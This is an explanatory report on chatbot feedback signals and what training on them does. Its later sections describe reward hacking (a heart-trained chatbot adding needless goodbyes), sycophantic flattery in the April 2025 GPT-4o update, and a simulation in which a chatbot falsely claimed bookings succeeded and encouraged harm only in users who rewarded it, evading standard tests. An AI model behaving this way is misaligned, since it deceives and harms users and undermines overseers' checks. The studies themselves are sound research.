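A company can also learn something from people who type nothing more, if they are using a mouse. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. The workers asked chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. In about half of the tasks, they saw two chatbots' answers side by side and said which they preferred.

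Models that used only the text of the question and answers predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that also used mouse and eye movements reached 64%. Mouse movements helped more, since accuracy fell to 61% without them and to 63% without eye movements. Participants tended to spend longer on the answer they liked and to read more of it.

The mouse was useful partly because participants had to move it over a long answer to scroll, so its position showed roughly where they were reading. With a short answer they could leave the mouse anywhere, and the model relied more on eye-tracking data. Results might therefore be quite different in an interface that people scroll by touch or with the keyboard.

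Reading time is also ambiguous, because people linger over passages that confuse them as well as ones that interest them. The participants weren't reading quite as they would at home, because they had to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on each task, and they knew they would have to choose an answer.

Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small chatbots. When the predictions used mouse movements but not eye movements, an AI judge scored the chatbots' answers 0.35 points higher on a ten-point scale than before this training. Training on participants' stated preferences raised the score by 0.11. Only the predictions came with a measure of confidence, which let the training concentrate on the clearest cases, so the difference doesn't mean that mouse movements reveal what people want better than their own choices do.

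Mouse and eye tracking also takes away users' choice about whether to give feedback. They can ignore the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but they can't read a long answer without scrolling. Chang and colleagues warn that their research could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

### Less selection, more ambiguity

Implicit signals reduce the bias that comes from who chooses to rate. The company can record leaving or scrolling for nearly everyone, however likely they are to use the rating buttons. The improvement is smaller for regenerations and typed complaints, because some people don't know about the regenerate button and others give up without complaining.

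In exchange, the company has to know how often people do the same thing after a good answer. Let s be the share of all answers that users regenerate, a the share of unsatisfactory answers that they regenerate, and b the share of the others. Then

share of unsatisfactory answers = (s − b) / (a − b)

In the first example, s is 3.6%, a is 10% and b is 2%, which gives the correct figure of 20%. If the company wrongly believes b is 1%, its estimate rises to 29%. If it believes b is 3%, the estimate falls to 9%. An error of one percentage point in b, the figure for contented users, can therefore more than halve the estimated share of bad answers.

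To estimate a and b, the company could ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied with particular answers, including some they hadn't regenerated. It would need separate estimates for stories and spreadsheets, and new ones whenever it changed the chatbot or the button. Even without such a survey, regenerations can help the company decide which answers to read. In the example, 56% of regenerated answers are unsatisfactory, compared with 20% of answers picked at random.

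## Satisfaction in the moment and endorsement on reflection

Users usually rate, regenerate or leave an answer before they know whether it helped. A user can test a spreadsheet formula within a minute, but she can't see the effect of a suggested apology until she has sent it, and she may have to wait a year to learn whether advice about quitting her job was good.

A rating of advice is therefore partly a forecast. The user rates the advice by how well she expects it to work, and often her main evidence is the answer itself. Suppose a vacuum cleaner has a 50% chance of handling dog hair, which the product page doesn't mention. If the chatbot says it can't tell, a shopper will think her chances are 50%. If it assures her that the vacuum will work, she may think they are 90%. The second answer will probably get more thumbs-ups that day, although half the people who rely on it will be disappointed.

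Early ratings can also be too harsh. The café owner gave a low rating to a warning that later saved her money. Collecting more early ratings won't help in either case, because users don't yet have the information they need to judge the response.

### Experienced, remembered and decision utility

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, separated several meanings of "utility" in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). Experienced utility is how good or bad something feels while it is happening. Remembered utility is how good or bad a person later judges it to have been. Decision utility is how much she wants it, as shown by her choices.

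Satisfaction in the moment and endorsement on reflection can differ even within a few minutes. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and added more, but most people chose it when the researchers asked which to repeat. They seem to have judged each trial largely by its worst moment and its end, and paid little attention to how long it lasted.

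A thumbs-up is closest to remembered utility, though the user looks back over minutes rather than years. Returning to the chatbot the next day is evidence of decision utility. Companies have no direct record of experienced utility. If people remember conversations the way they remember holding a hand in cold water, a warm closing line could raise the rating of a frustrating half-hour conversation.

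None of the three is the same as endorsement on reflection. A user might remember a conversation as delightful and want another, but still conclude that the advice was bad once she learned what happened.

### A person with two sets of preferences

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan study a related conflict in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They model a media user who has impulsive preferences, which respond to whatever is in front of her, and reflective ones, which take account of what else she could do with her time. They measure her welfare by the reflective preferences alone. In the model, the platform's operator wants to make her better off but observes only how much she uses the platform.

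A simplified version with invented numbers shows how use can rise while welfare falls. A woman opens a chatbot with one question. On reflection, she values the answer at 10 and the time that each exchange takes at 2, and further exchanges are worth nothing to her. After every exchange, though, there is a probability p that something in the answer tempts her into another. She will have 1/(1 − p) exchanges on average, so her average welfare is

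10 − 2/(1 − p)

| Chance of being tempted into another exchange | Average number of exchanges | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 8 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 75% | 4 | 2 |
| 80% | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | −10 |

If the company makes the endings of its answers more tempting, the woman's use will double and then double again, leaving her worse off each time. Above 80%, she would be better off not opening the chatbot at all. If she realises this, her use will drop to zero after climbing steadily. Kleinberg and his co-authors find the same pattern in their full model, where small changes keep raising engagement until users suddenly quit.

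More use can also mean more welfare. If the company improves the chatbot so that it usefully answers three of her questions, and nothing tempts her to go on, she has three exchanges and a welfare of 24. The four exchanges in the table left her with a welfare of 2. The company can't tell from the number of exchanges alone that the three were better for her.

It is unclear which preferences a thumbs-up expresses. Clicking it is more deliberate than continuing the conversation without thinking, but a user can do it while she is still enjoying the chatbot's flattery. The model is also built on the assumption that the reflective preferences are the ones that count, which could be criticized as paternalistic.

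### Ratings of conversations that could mislead

*Who's in Charge?* is the largest study of how these problems show up in real ratings. Sharma and colleagues sampled 563,612 conversations that Claude's users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025, about 43,000 from each full month. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive.

After the screening step, Claude Opus 4.5 read the conversation up to the rated message and graded three kinds of potential harm as none, mild, moderate or severe:

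- Distorted beliefs. The grade was moderate if, for example, the chatbot supported a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusion or made up information.
- Distorted value judgements. The grade was moderate if the user regularly relied on the chatbot to say what was right or wrong, and severe if she handed over her moral judgement systematically.
- Distorted actions. The grade was moderate if the user delegated some significant decisions, and severe if she delegated many across different parts of her life.

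The grades describe what a conversation could lead to, so a moderate or severe grade doesn't mean anyone was harmed. A user who has the chatbot write a difficult message to her sister may send it and be glad she did. The model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but agreement within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

For all three kinds, conversations graded moderate or severe had a higher positivity rate than the 79.8% baseline. Sharma and colleagues found the pattern in every subject area, so it doesn't occur just because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

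Some of the difference may come from timing, however. Conversations with moderate or severe grades became more common after May 2025, and the positivity rate for all conversations also rose over time, from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July 2025. Even if users rated these conversations like others from the same month, their positivity rate would be above the average for the whole period because more of them came later. This could account for a gap of up to about four percentage points.

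The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, the positivity rate was still above the baseline. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of what they now believed, and most showed no regret. Where users had acted or made judgements against their own values, the rate was well below the baseline. In a typical case, someone had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then come back to say it "wasn't me".

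This contrast fits the idea that ratings fall once people see that something has gone wrong, but it is partly a result of the method. The main evidence that users had acted against their values was that they said so in the conversation, and someone who has just typed that she regrets taking the chatbot's advice is unlikely to click thumbs-up. People who sent a drafted message and were happy with it had less reason to return. The low ratings therefore don't show how often users come to regret such messages. The result for value judgements may also rest on few cases, since the same method found no such cases in the 1.5 million randomly sampled conversations.

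Sharma and colleagues also point out that users chose whether to rate, that the ratings apply to whole conversations, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask a chatbot to confirm their suspicions might give high ratings whatever it says. The safest conclusion is that the risky features of these conversations did not put users off enough to lower the ratings. Even that is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect such conversations by looking for thumbs-downs.

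### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments can supply the missing comparison by giving similar people different answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) reports three such experiments, with 2,405 American participants. The 2025 preprint included two of them.

In the most realistic study, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half talked to a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and the other half to one that disapproved. In the other two studies, people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. The dilemmas came from an internet forum whose members had judged the person in each one to be in the wrong. All answers were on scales from 1 to 7.

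| Effect of the endorsing reply | Real conflict (800 people) | Imagined, first experiment (804) | Imagined, second experiment (801) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.46 | +0.64 | +0.90 |
| Belief in being right | +1.03 | +2.07 | +1.55 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −1.34 | −1.04 |

People rated the endorsing replies higher and were more willing to use the same source again. A company that chose between the two chatbots by ratings would pick the one that left people less willing to apologise. In the imagined dilemmas, participants also wrote to the other person. Half of those who had read an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

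Cheng and colleagues measured everything in one sitting, so they compared ratings with intentions, not with what people did later or how they felt about it. Someone who leaves the experiment feeling vindicated may still apologise that evening. A crowd had already decided who was at fault in the imagined dilemmas, but there was no such verdict for the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

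The experiments had no neutral chatbot either, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The higher ratings may therefore come as much from people disliking being told they were wrong as from their liking being told they were right. This helps reconcile the results with *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, where people liked an extra-flattering chatbot no more than an ordinary one. The endorsing chatbot in the study of real conflicts took the user's side about as often as leading commercial chatbots do. People may prefer that much agreement to disapproval without wanting more.

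A longer study suggests that the preference can last while satisfaction outside the chat declines. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five experiments with 3,075 people, including a three-week experiment with a sample chosen to resemble the American population. By the end of the three weeks, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real social lives. When given a choice of response styles, most people picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which of those reasons a user had.

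### Liking and wanting over four weeks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tracked how ratings changed over four weeks. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of the open-weight model Llama that differed in how much they behaved like a friend. They created these versions by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, in the model's internal activity. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about itself, while the coldest was formal and distant. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday and rated it after each conversation on scales from 0 to 100.

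After the first conversation, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly versions somewhat less engaging and the distant ones more so. A company that tested both for a day would have overestimated the lasting appeal of friendliness almost threefold.

By contrast, the friendly and distant versions received almost the same average helpfulness ratings, 0.2 points apart, and this comparison stayed stable over the month. Users' first impressions of how the versions compared therefore held up for helpfulness but mostly not for engagement, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating combines these two judgments.

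While the friendly versions were losing their appeal, people grew more attached to them. In weekly reports, participants rated their sadness at the end of conversations 6 points higher on average with the friendly versions, and the gap widened over the month. Users of the friendly versions also ended the study more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet after four weeks they had about the same emotional health as the others (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations) and about the same social health (0.04, which could easily be chance). They did feel slightly better immediately after each conversation.

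Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking". They sorted participants by whether each person's wanting and liking had risen or fallen, and 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. In the whole sample, about 68% came to want the chatbot more and 41% came to like it less, so 28% would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated. Wanting and liking therefore moved together more often than expected by chance.

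Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a distant one, about one more person ended up wanting it more and liking it less. The effect is modest, and the study found no harm to health from it. But it means that a rise in return visits, which many companies would take as good news, can come from people who enjoy the visits less.

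### Following advice and feeling better

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, looked beyond ratings and intentions by asking people weeks later what they had done. They recruited 2,302 people in Britain. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% answered a second survey.

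Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had also offered suggestions. So people often follow advice they didn't ask for, and they may exaggerate how much they follow. Still, more than 60% said they had followed advice that an AI model classed as high-stakes.

Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. By the second survey there was no clear difference. People who said they had followed the advice rated its effect on their feelings roughly one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. But the difference was just as large for advice about hobbies, so it may only show that people who act on suggestions also tend to report feeling better.

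The early dip matters as much as the lack of a lasting benefit when interpreting ratings. Thinking about a failing marriage is less pleasant than talking about gardening, even if the conversation goes well. If users' mood affects their ratings, a chatbot that helps people face problems will look worse than one that distracts them, but in this study the difference in well-being was gone within three weeks.

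People who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had done so. Once Luettgau and colleagues accounted for this intention, people's ratings of how valuable the advice was for them had no clear additional link with following it. A company that wants to know whether advice will influence someone's life might learn more by asking "Will you do this?" than "Was this good?", though neither answer would show whether the person should follow the advice.

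### Getting a later judgement

The obvious way to learn what users later think of a conversation is to follow up with them. Luettgau and colleagues show that this can work with paid participants, almost all of whom came back. A company that emailed ordinary users about a conversation from three weeks ago would get far fewer replies. It would also have to keep the conversation linked to the user, which conflicts with promises such as Anthropic's to remove that link before using feedback.

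A user's later judgement is also hard to attribute to a particular answer. Kirk's participants had about twenty conversations, so if someone felt lonelier at the end of the month, no single message would be the cause. By the time users give their later judgements, the company may have replaced the model. It could avoid some of these problems by surveying a random sample of users and training a model to predict their later judgements from the conversations alone. The predictions would be available immediately, but the company would need to check them whenever the chatbot changed.

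Kaiqu Liang and colleagues propose a faster alternative in *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A language model simulates what happens after the user acts on an answer, and an evaluator, either a person or an AI model standing in for one, sees the simulation before rating the answer. In the vacuum cleaner example, the evaluator would see the shopper take the machine home and find that it can't pick up dog hair, so the confident answer would no longer look better than the honest one.

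The method works by telling evaluators the outcome, not by letting time pass. An evaluator who knows the outcome doesn't have to rely on the chatbot's prediction, so the chatbot gains less by making it more optimistic. Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Training on immediate ratings made the chatbots more misleading even as satisfaction rose, whereas training on simulated hindsight produced advice that served users better.

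These cases suit simulation because a shopper's aim is clear and a product either has a feature or doesn't. It is much harder to simulate what will happen if someone confronts her mother. If the simulator makes the same mistake as the chatbot and predicts that the confrontation will go well, the evaluator will approve of bad advice with more confidence than before. The paper proves that simulated outcomes can help even when they come from the chatbot's own model of the world, but the proof depends on assumptions about how evaluators use those outcomes.

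A third approach, used in research on social media, is to ask people what they want instead of inferring it from what they do. Smitha Milli and colleagues, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), showed Twitter users posts that the site's algorithm had picked to maximise engagement, along with the latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm's political posts were angrier and more hostile to the other side, and users did not prefer them to those in the chronological feed. When the researchers re-ranked posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but the new ranking also risked showing people more of their own side's views.

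Milli's participants gave their opinions while looking at the posts, so the experiment compares behaviour with stated preference, not an early judgement with a late one. A thumbs-up is more like a stated preference than a click on an infuriating post, which is a reason to prefer thumbs to return visits or conversation length. This doesn't help with advice, because someone can judge on sight whether she wants to see a post but not whether she should take a job.

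### Are later judgements better?

Later judgements also have faults. A user who looks back on a long conversation may remember its best moment and its ending but forget that she spent an hour correcting errors. Her mood on the day of the survey may also affect her answer. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed came mainly from repeated use, and less from whether it had personal information about them. A higher rating on the fifth day might therefore reflect familiarity as much as experience of the advice.

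Luck is a more serious problem. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had people judge decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate. They thought worse of the same decision, made with the same information, when they read that it had turned out badly. If the café owner had ignored the warning, opened her café and prospered because an office block went up next door, she would remember the warning as bad advice, although it was sound when she got it.

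Suppose good advice works out 70% of the time and poor advice 50% of the time, and a chatbot gives equal amounts of each. If users endorse whatever worked, 58% of the advice they endorse is good, only a little more than the 50% they would get by endorsing advice at random. Users also see only one of the possible outcomes, so someone who heeds a warning may never find out what would have happened if she had ignored it.

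Users don't always learn the missing facts later, either. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. If one of them were asked a year later whether Claude had been right that her neighbours were conspiring, she might say yes, and be more certain than on the first day. A delayed survey therefore doesn't necessarily measure considered endorsement.

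Mood and the last few lines of the conversation also affect the early rating, and the user knows even less about the outcome when giving it. The early rating is the right one for questions about the experience itself, such as whether an explanation was confusing, because people forget such details quickly. A late judgement has an advantage for questions about whether advice worked, because some of the evidence is available by then.

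Companies can also reduce the effect of luck by running an A/B test and surveying 1,000 users of each version a month later. If one version's advice works 70% of the time and the other's works 50% of the time, about 700 users of the first and 500 of the second would have good outcomes, a difference far too large to be chance. Random assignment would not remove an error that one version causes, such as a false belief its users still hold when they answer the survey.

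## What models learn when trained to earn good ratings

Ratings may be a fair guide to the quality of a chatbot's answers until a company trains the chatbot to earn high ratings, and a poor guide afterward. Users often send a heart in reply to a goodbye because it usually comes after the chatbot has helped them, so goodbyes and satisfaction go together in the company's logs. But a chatbot can say goodbye without having helped anyone, and training makes whatever raises the score more common, whether or not the developers intended it.

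Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way the score's designers didn't intend. This can happen without any planning by the model. If one of four candidate answers happens to include a warm farewell and scores highest, the training procedure makes farewells slightly more likely, and after thousands of steps they may be common. Training a model on a measure is therefore a much harder test of that measure than checking for a correlation in old logs.

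### Meta's heart predictor

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. Hearts are rare, but Meta AI has enough users to supply plenty of them. The researchers admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes", which they check later.

Their reward model, P[Love], scored the answer with a heart above the one without in about 85% of pairs from conversations that took place after its training data ended. Some of that success may come from recognising the kind of conversation. Hearts are more common in emotional chats, so a model that could only tell an emotional chat from a recipe request would also do better than chance.

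A reward model used to train a chatbot has to compare answers to the same message, but users almost never rate more than one. Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn to make these comparisons from separate ratings. They took a public collection of paired answers, in which annotators had marked the better one, and randomly discarded one answer from each pair. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two than one trained on the full pairs. This is encouraging, but good and bad answers were about equally common on every topic in that data, which isn't true of real ratings.

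*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a series of chatbots in live use, found that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varied greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Reward models could therefore score well by detecting the use instead of judging the answer. They also gave too much weight to how happy the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

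Across ten earlier models, P[Love]'s scores had a 0.95 correlation with changes in how often users reacted with a heart. But Meta hadn't trained any of those models to raise the score, so the correlation couldn't show what would happen once Meta did.

### Three versions of one chatbot

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight was given to predicted hearts. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety had a weight of 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million messages.

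| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is far too large to be chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, since its 95% interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%. That calculation treats each message as independent, so if some users send several hearts, the true interval is wider. Hearts also stayed rare. The version with the most earned 1,280 per million answers, an increase of 280, and the test didn't measure what people thought of the other 998,720 answers.

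The researchers report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score comes from a reward model and has no natural zero. Point differences are easier to interpret. The reward model was trained on pairs of answers so that a difference of d points predicts that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). The drop of 0.07 points then means that annotators would prefer the ordinary version's answer about 52% of the time, and the drop of 0.25 means about 56%. Applying the formula to averages is only approximate, but it suggests a modest loss in the first case and a noticeable one in the second.

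The average P[Love] score rose by 18% and 33%, roughly in line with the rise in hearts. Training therefore raised both the score and the number of hearts users sent, so any failure came from choosing hearts as the target.

The most visible change was in tone. The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. For someone who wants company, a warmer answer may be better, so the change in tone isn't necessarily reward hacking.

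### Goodbyes, questions and refusals

The goodbyes are a clearer case. In one of the paper's examples, a user returned to an earlier conversation with a greeting, and the chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with the most weight on hearts said goodbye each time. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

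But the goodbyes can't explain much of the 28% increase in hearts. Even if the extra goodbyes earned hearts as often as the genuine ones had, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. It is much harder to tell whether many slightly warmer answers have also become slightly less honest than it was to count goodbyes.

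Both heart-trained versions ended about half as many answers with a follow-up question as the ordinary version did. When a user said their day was going badly, the ordinary version finished by asking what was on their mind, while the preferred answer finished with reassurance and a list of places to get help. When Pang and colleagues instead selected answers to get a reply, this made their chatbot ask more questions. A company's choice of signal can push a chatbot towards ending or prolonging conversations, but neither signal shows whether a particular user needed a follow-up question.

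Thumbs-up ratings have a similar bias. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks what they mean, then click it on the concrete answer that follows. A reward model trained on these clicks therefore scores a long answer higher than a clarifying question, even when the question made the later answer good.

Refusals also score poorly, because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just turned them down, even if it was right to. Filtering unsafe examples out of the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. It seems to have mostly done so, although unsafe answers still rose by more than one percentage point. P[Love] was also a poor measure of factual accuracy, and there was no comparable reward to make up for that.

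The goodbyes may have arisen partly because each reward model scored answers to its own set of messages. On messages where hearts were the goal, nothing directly penalised an unhelpful farewell. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the answer also scores high on helpfulness. A farewell could then still earn a reward when the user is leaving, but should not when the user has just said hello.

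### Hearts and coming back

The main evidence that hearts track satisfaction is that they correlate with users returning. Users whose first-day heart ratio was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. If 30% of new users normally return, 8% higher odds would correspond to about 32% returning.

The analysis controlled for how many messages and images each user requested on the first day, so heavier use alone doesn't explain the link. But people who came to talk about their feelings may send more hearts and return more often than people who came to convert a recipe, however good the answers are.

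The correlation also implies a very small effect. If the ratio means hearts per answer, ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate, while the heart-heavy version raised the average by less than 0.03 percentage points. Even if whatever earned those hearts also made people return as much as the correlation suggests, the odds of returning would rise by about 0.02%.

The A/B test could have shown this directly, because Meta assigned users to versions at random, so any difference in how many returned would have been due to the versions. Han and colleagues report how hearts changed but not how many users returned, and they list retention among the signals they would like to explore.

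Even if more people had returned, that wouldn't show they were better off. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". The article also describes a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This makes frequent use a poor sign that someone is doing well, though it doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more.

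### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure with ratings was an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. A week later, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

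Changes to a reward can pass separate tests and still fail together, even if none of them is especially bad. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward scores an honest answer 0.4 points higher than a flattering one, while three new signals each score the flattering answer 0.15 points higher. The honest answer still leads by 0.25 points with any one of the new signals, and by 0.1 with any two. With all three it trails by 0.05, and training starts to push towards flattery.

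OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release looked good, though none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users who tried the update in a small A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

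Hill and Valentino-DeVries, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that OpenAI had narrowed many candidates down to a handful for the A/B test. One, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. ChatGPT's tone team objected that HH prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released HH but withdrew it within days. If flattery raises both ratings and return visits, neither measure can be used to check the other.

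The reporters write that, after OpenAI withdrew the update, its teams concluded that the problem came from giving too much weight to exchanges users had liked. OpenAI's own early assessment was more cautious and attributed the problem to several changes. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the thumbs reward and compare the two versions, and it hasn't published such a comparison.

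The new reward may not have been the whole cause. OpenAI went back to a version from March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates, including the March one, as too sycophantic. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made the March version flatter people. The reward may well have made the flattery worse, but the chatbot would still have flattered people without it.

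The angry reaction after the release doesn't prove that the A/B test misread the average user. People who complained on social media were as self-selected as people who click thumbs, and many others may have enjoyed the praise. Users may also enjoy flattery at first and tire of it after many answers. Either way, the test measured what users liked, while the company objected to HH on the grounds that an assistant fails its user when it calls a bad business idea promising, even if she's delighted.

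OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the A/B results look good. But it didn't give up on ratings. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Someone who had worked on the model told the reporters that relying on such signals earlier had produced a "wow" increase in daily users. Altman reportedly thought the company had dealt with the worst side effects. The increase gives OpenAI a commercial reason to try again, but it is evidence only of popularity.

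### Simulated users who reward harm

The GPT-4o update flattered people fairly indiscriminately. A chatbot could also treat people differently according to what each will reward, which would be worse. Testing this ethically on real people would be hard, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

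The researchers started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. In most of the experiments, another copy of that model played the user and rated answers from 1 to 10. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with the new version.

In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, a hotel or a table, and the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had gone through. When the researchers had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead, which would be harder for a company to notice. For example, it raised doubts about the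 weather at their destination.

In one experiment, simulated users talked to a chatbot about problems such as drinking, gambling or violence. At first, every user rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The researchers then changed the setup so that only 2% of users did this and the rest responded well to good advice. The trained chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave suitable advice to nearly everyone else.

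This follows from the training, because a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can raise its score with one without losing anything with the other. The selection of extreme ratings may also have contributed. If the 2% gave top marks whenever the chatbot encouraged them, they could have supplied almost a third of the thumbs-up examples, since only about 6% of conversations counted as thumbs-up. Real ratings could have the same weakness, because people with strong reactions are probably more likely to leave a rating.

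Ordinary checks would probably miss a chatbot like this. It scored no differently from the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. An A/B test would help even less, because the 2% would give higher ratings, the others would notice nothing, and the average rating would go up. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores on the public tests but did little to reduce the harm in this setting, even when those examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data.

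The simulation shows how training on ratings that reward harm affects a chatbot, but not how many people give such ratings, since Williams and colleagues instructed their simulated users to give them. Real users gave above-average ratings to Claude conversations that could distort their beliefs or choices, which suggests that some people do reward harm, though few of those conversations were as extreme as one where a chatbot urges a gambler on. The researchers also concede that some set-ups are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. The chatbots were small models from 2024, and they learned from the simulated ratings with no competing reward for honesty.

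Another objection is that the chatbot could identify vulnerable users too easily, because it could read descriptions that called some of them gullible. Williams and colleagues answered this with further experiments in which half of the users rewarded harm. In one, the descriptions differed only in saying that these users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use colour preference to tell them apart. In another, nothing distinguished the two groups at the start, so the chatbot had to rely on what users said during the conversation. Even without a label, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this, but also in 20% of those with users who didn't.

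Paid annotators can be misled too. Williams and colleagues point to an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on annotators' feedback led models to persuade real people that wrong answers were right. But an annotator usually judges a stranger's conversation with a chatbot that knows nothing about the annotator, while a user rating her own conversation has often just told the chatbot what she fears and what she hopes to hear.

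### Ratings as one signal among several

Companies still have reason to use ratings, because users notice faults that annotators and automatic judges miss. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that thumbs data "is often useful" because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In Meta's experiment, the version trained with a small weight on hearts earned more of them and was slightly less helpful. The researchers saw none of the repeated goodbyes that the more heavily weighted version produced.

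A small weight is not necessarily safe, because its effect depends on the other rewards. If none of them measures honesty, nothing counteracts even a slight preference for flattery. Meta's researchers tried several weights and examined how each changed the answers, which is more reliable than simply choosing a low one. They also advise using P[Love] in release decisions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and instruction following.

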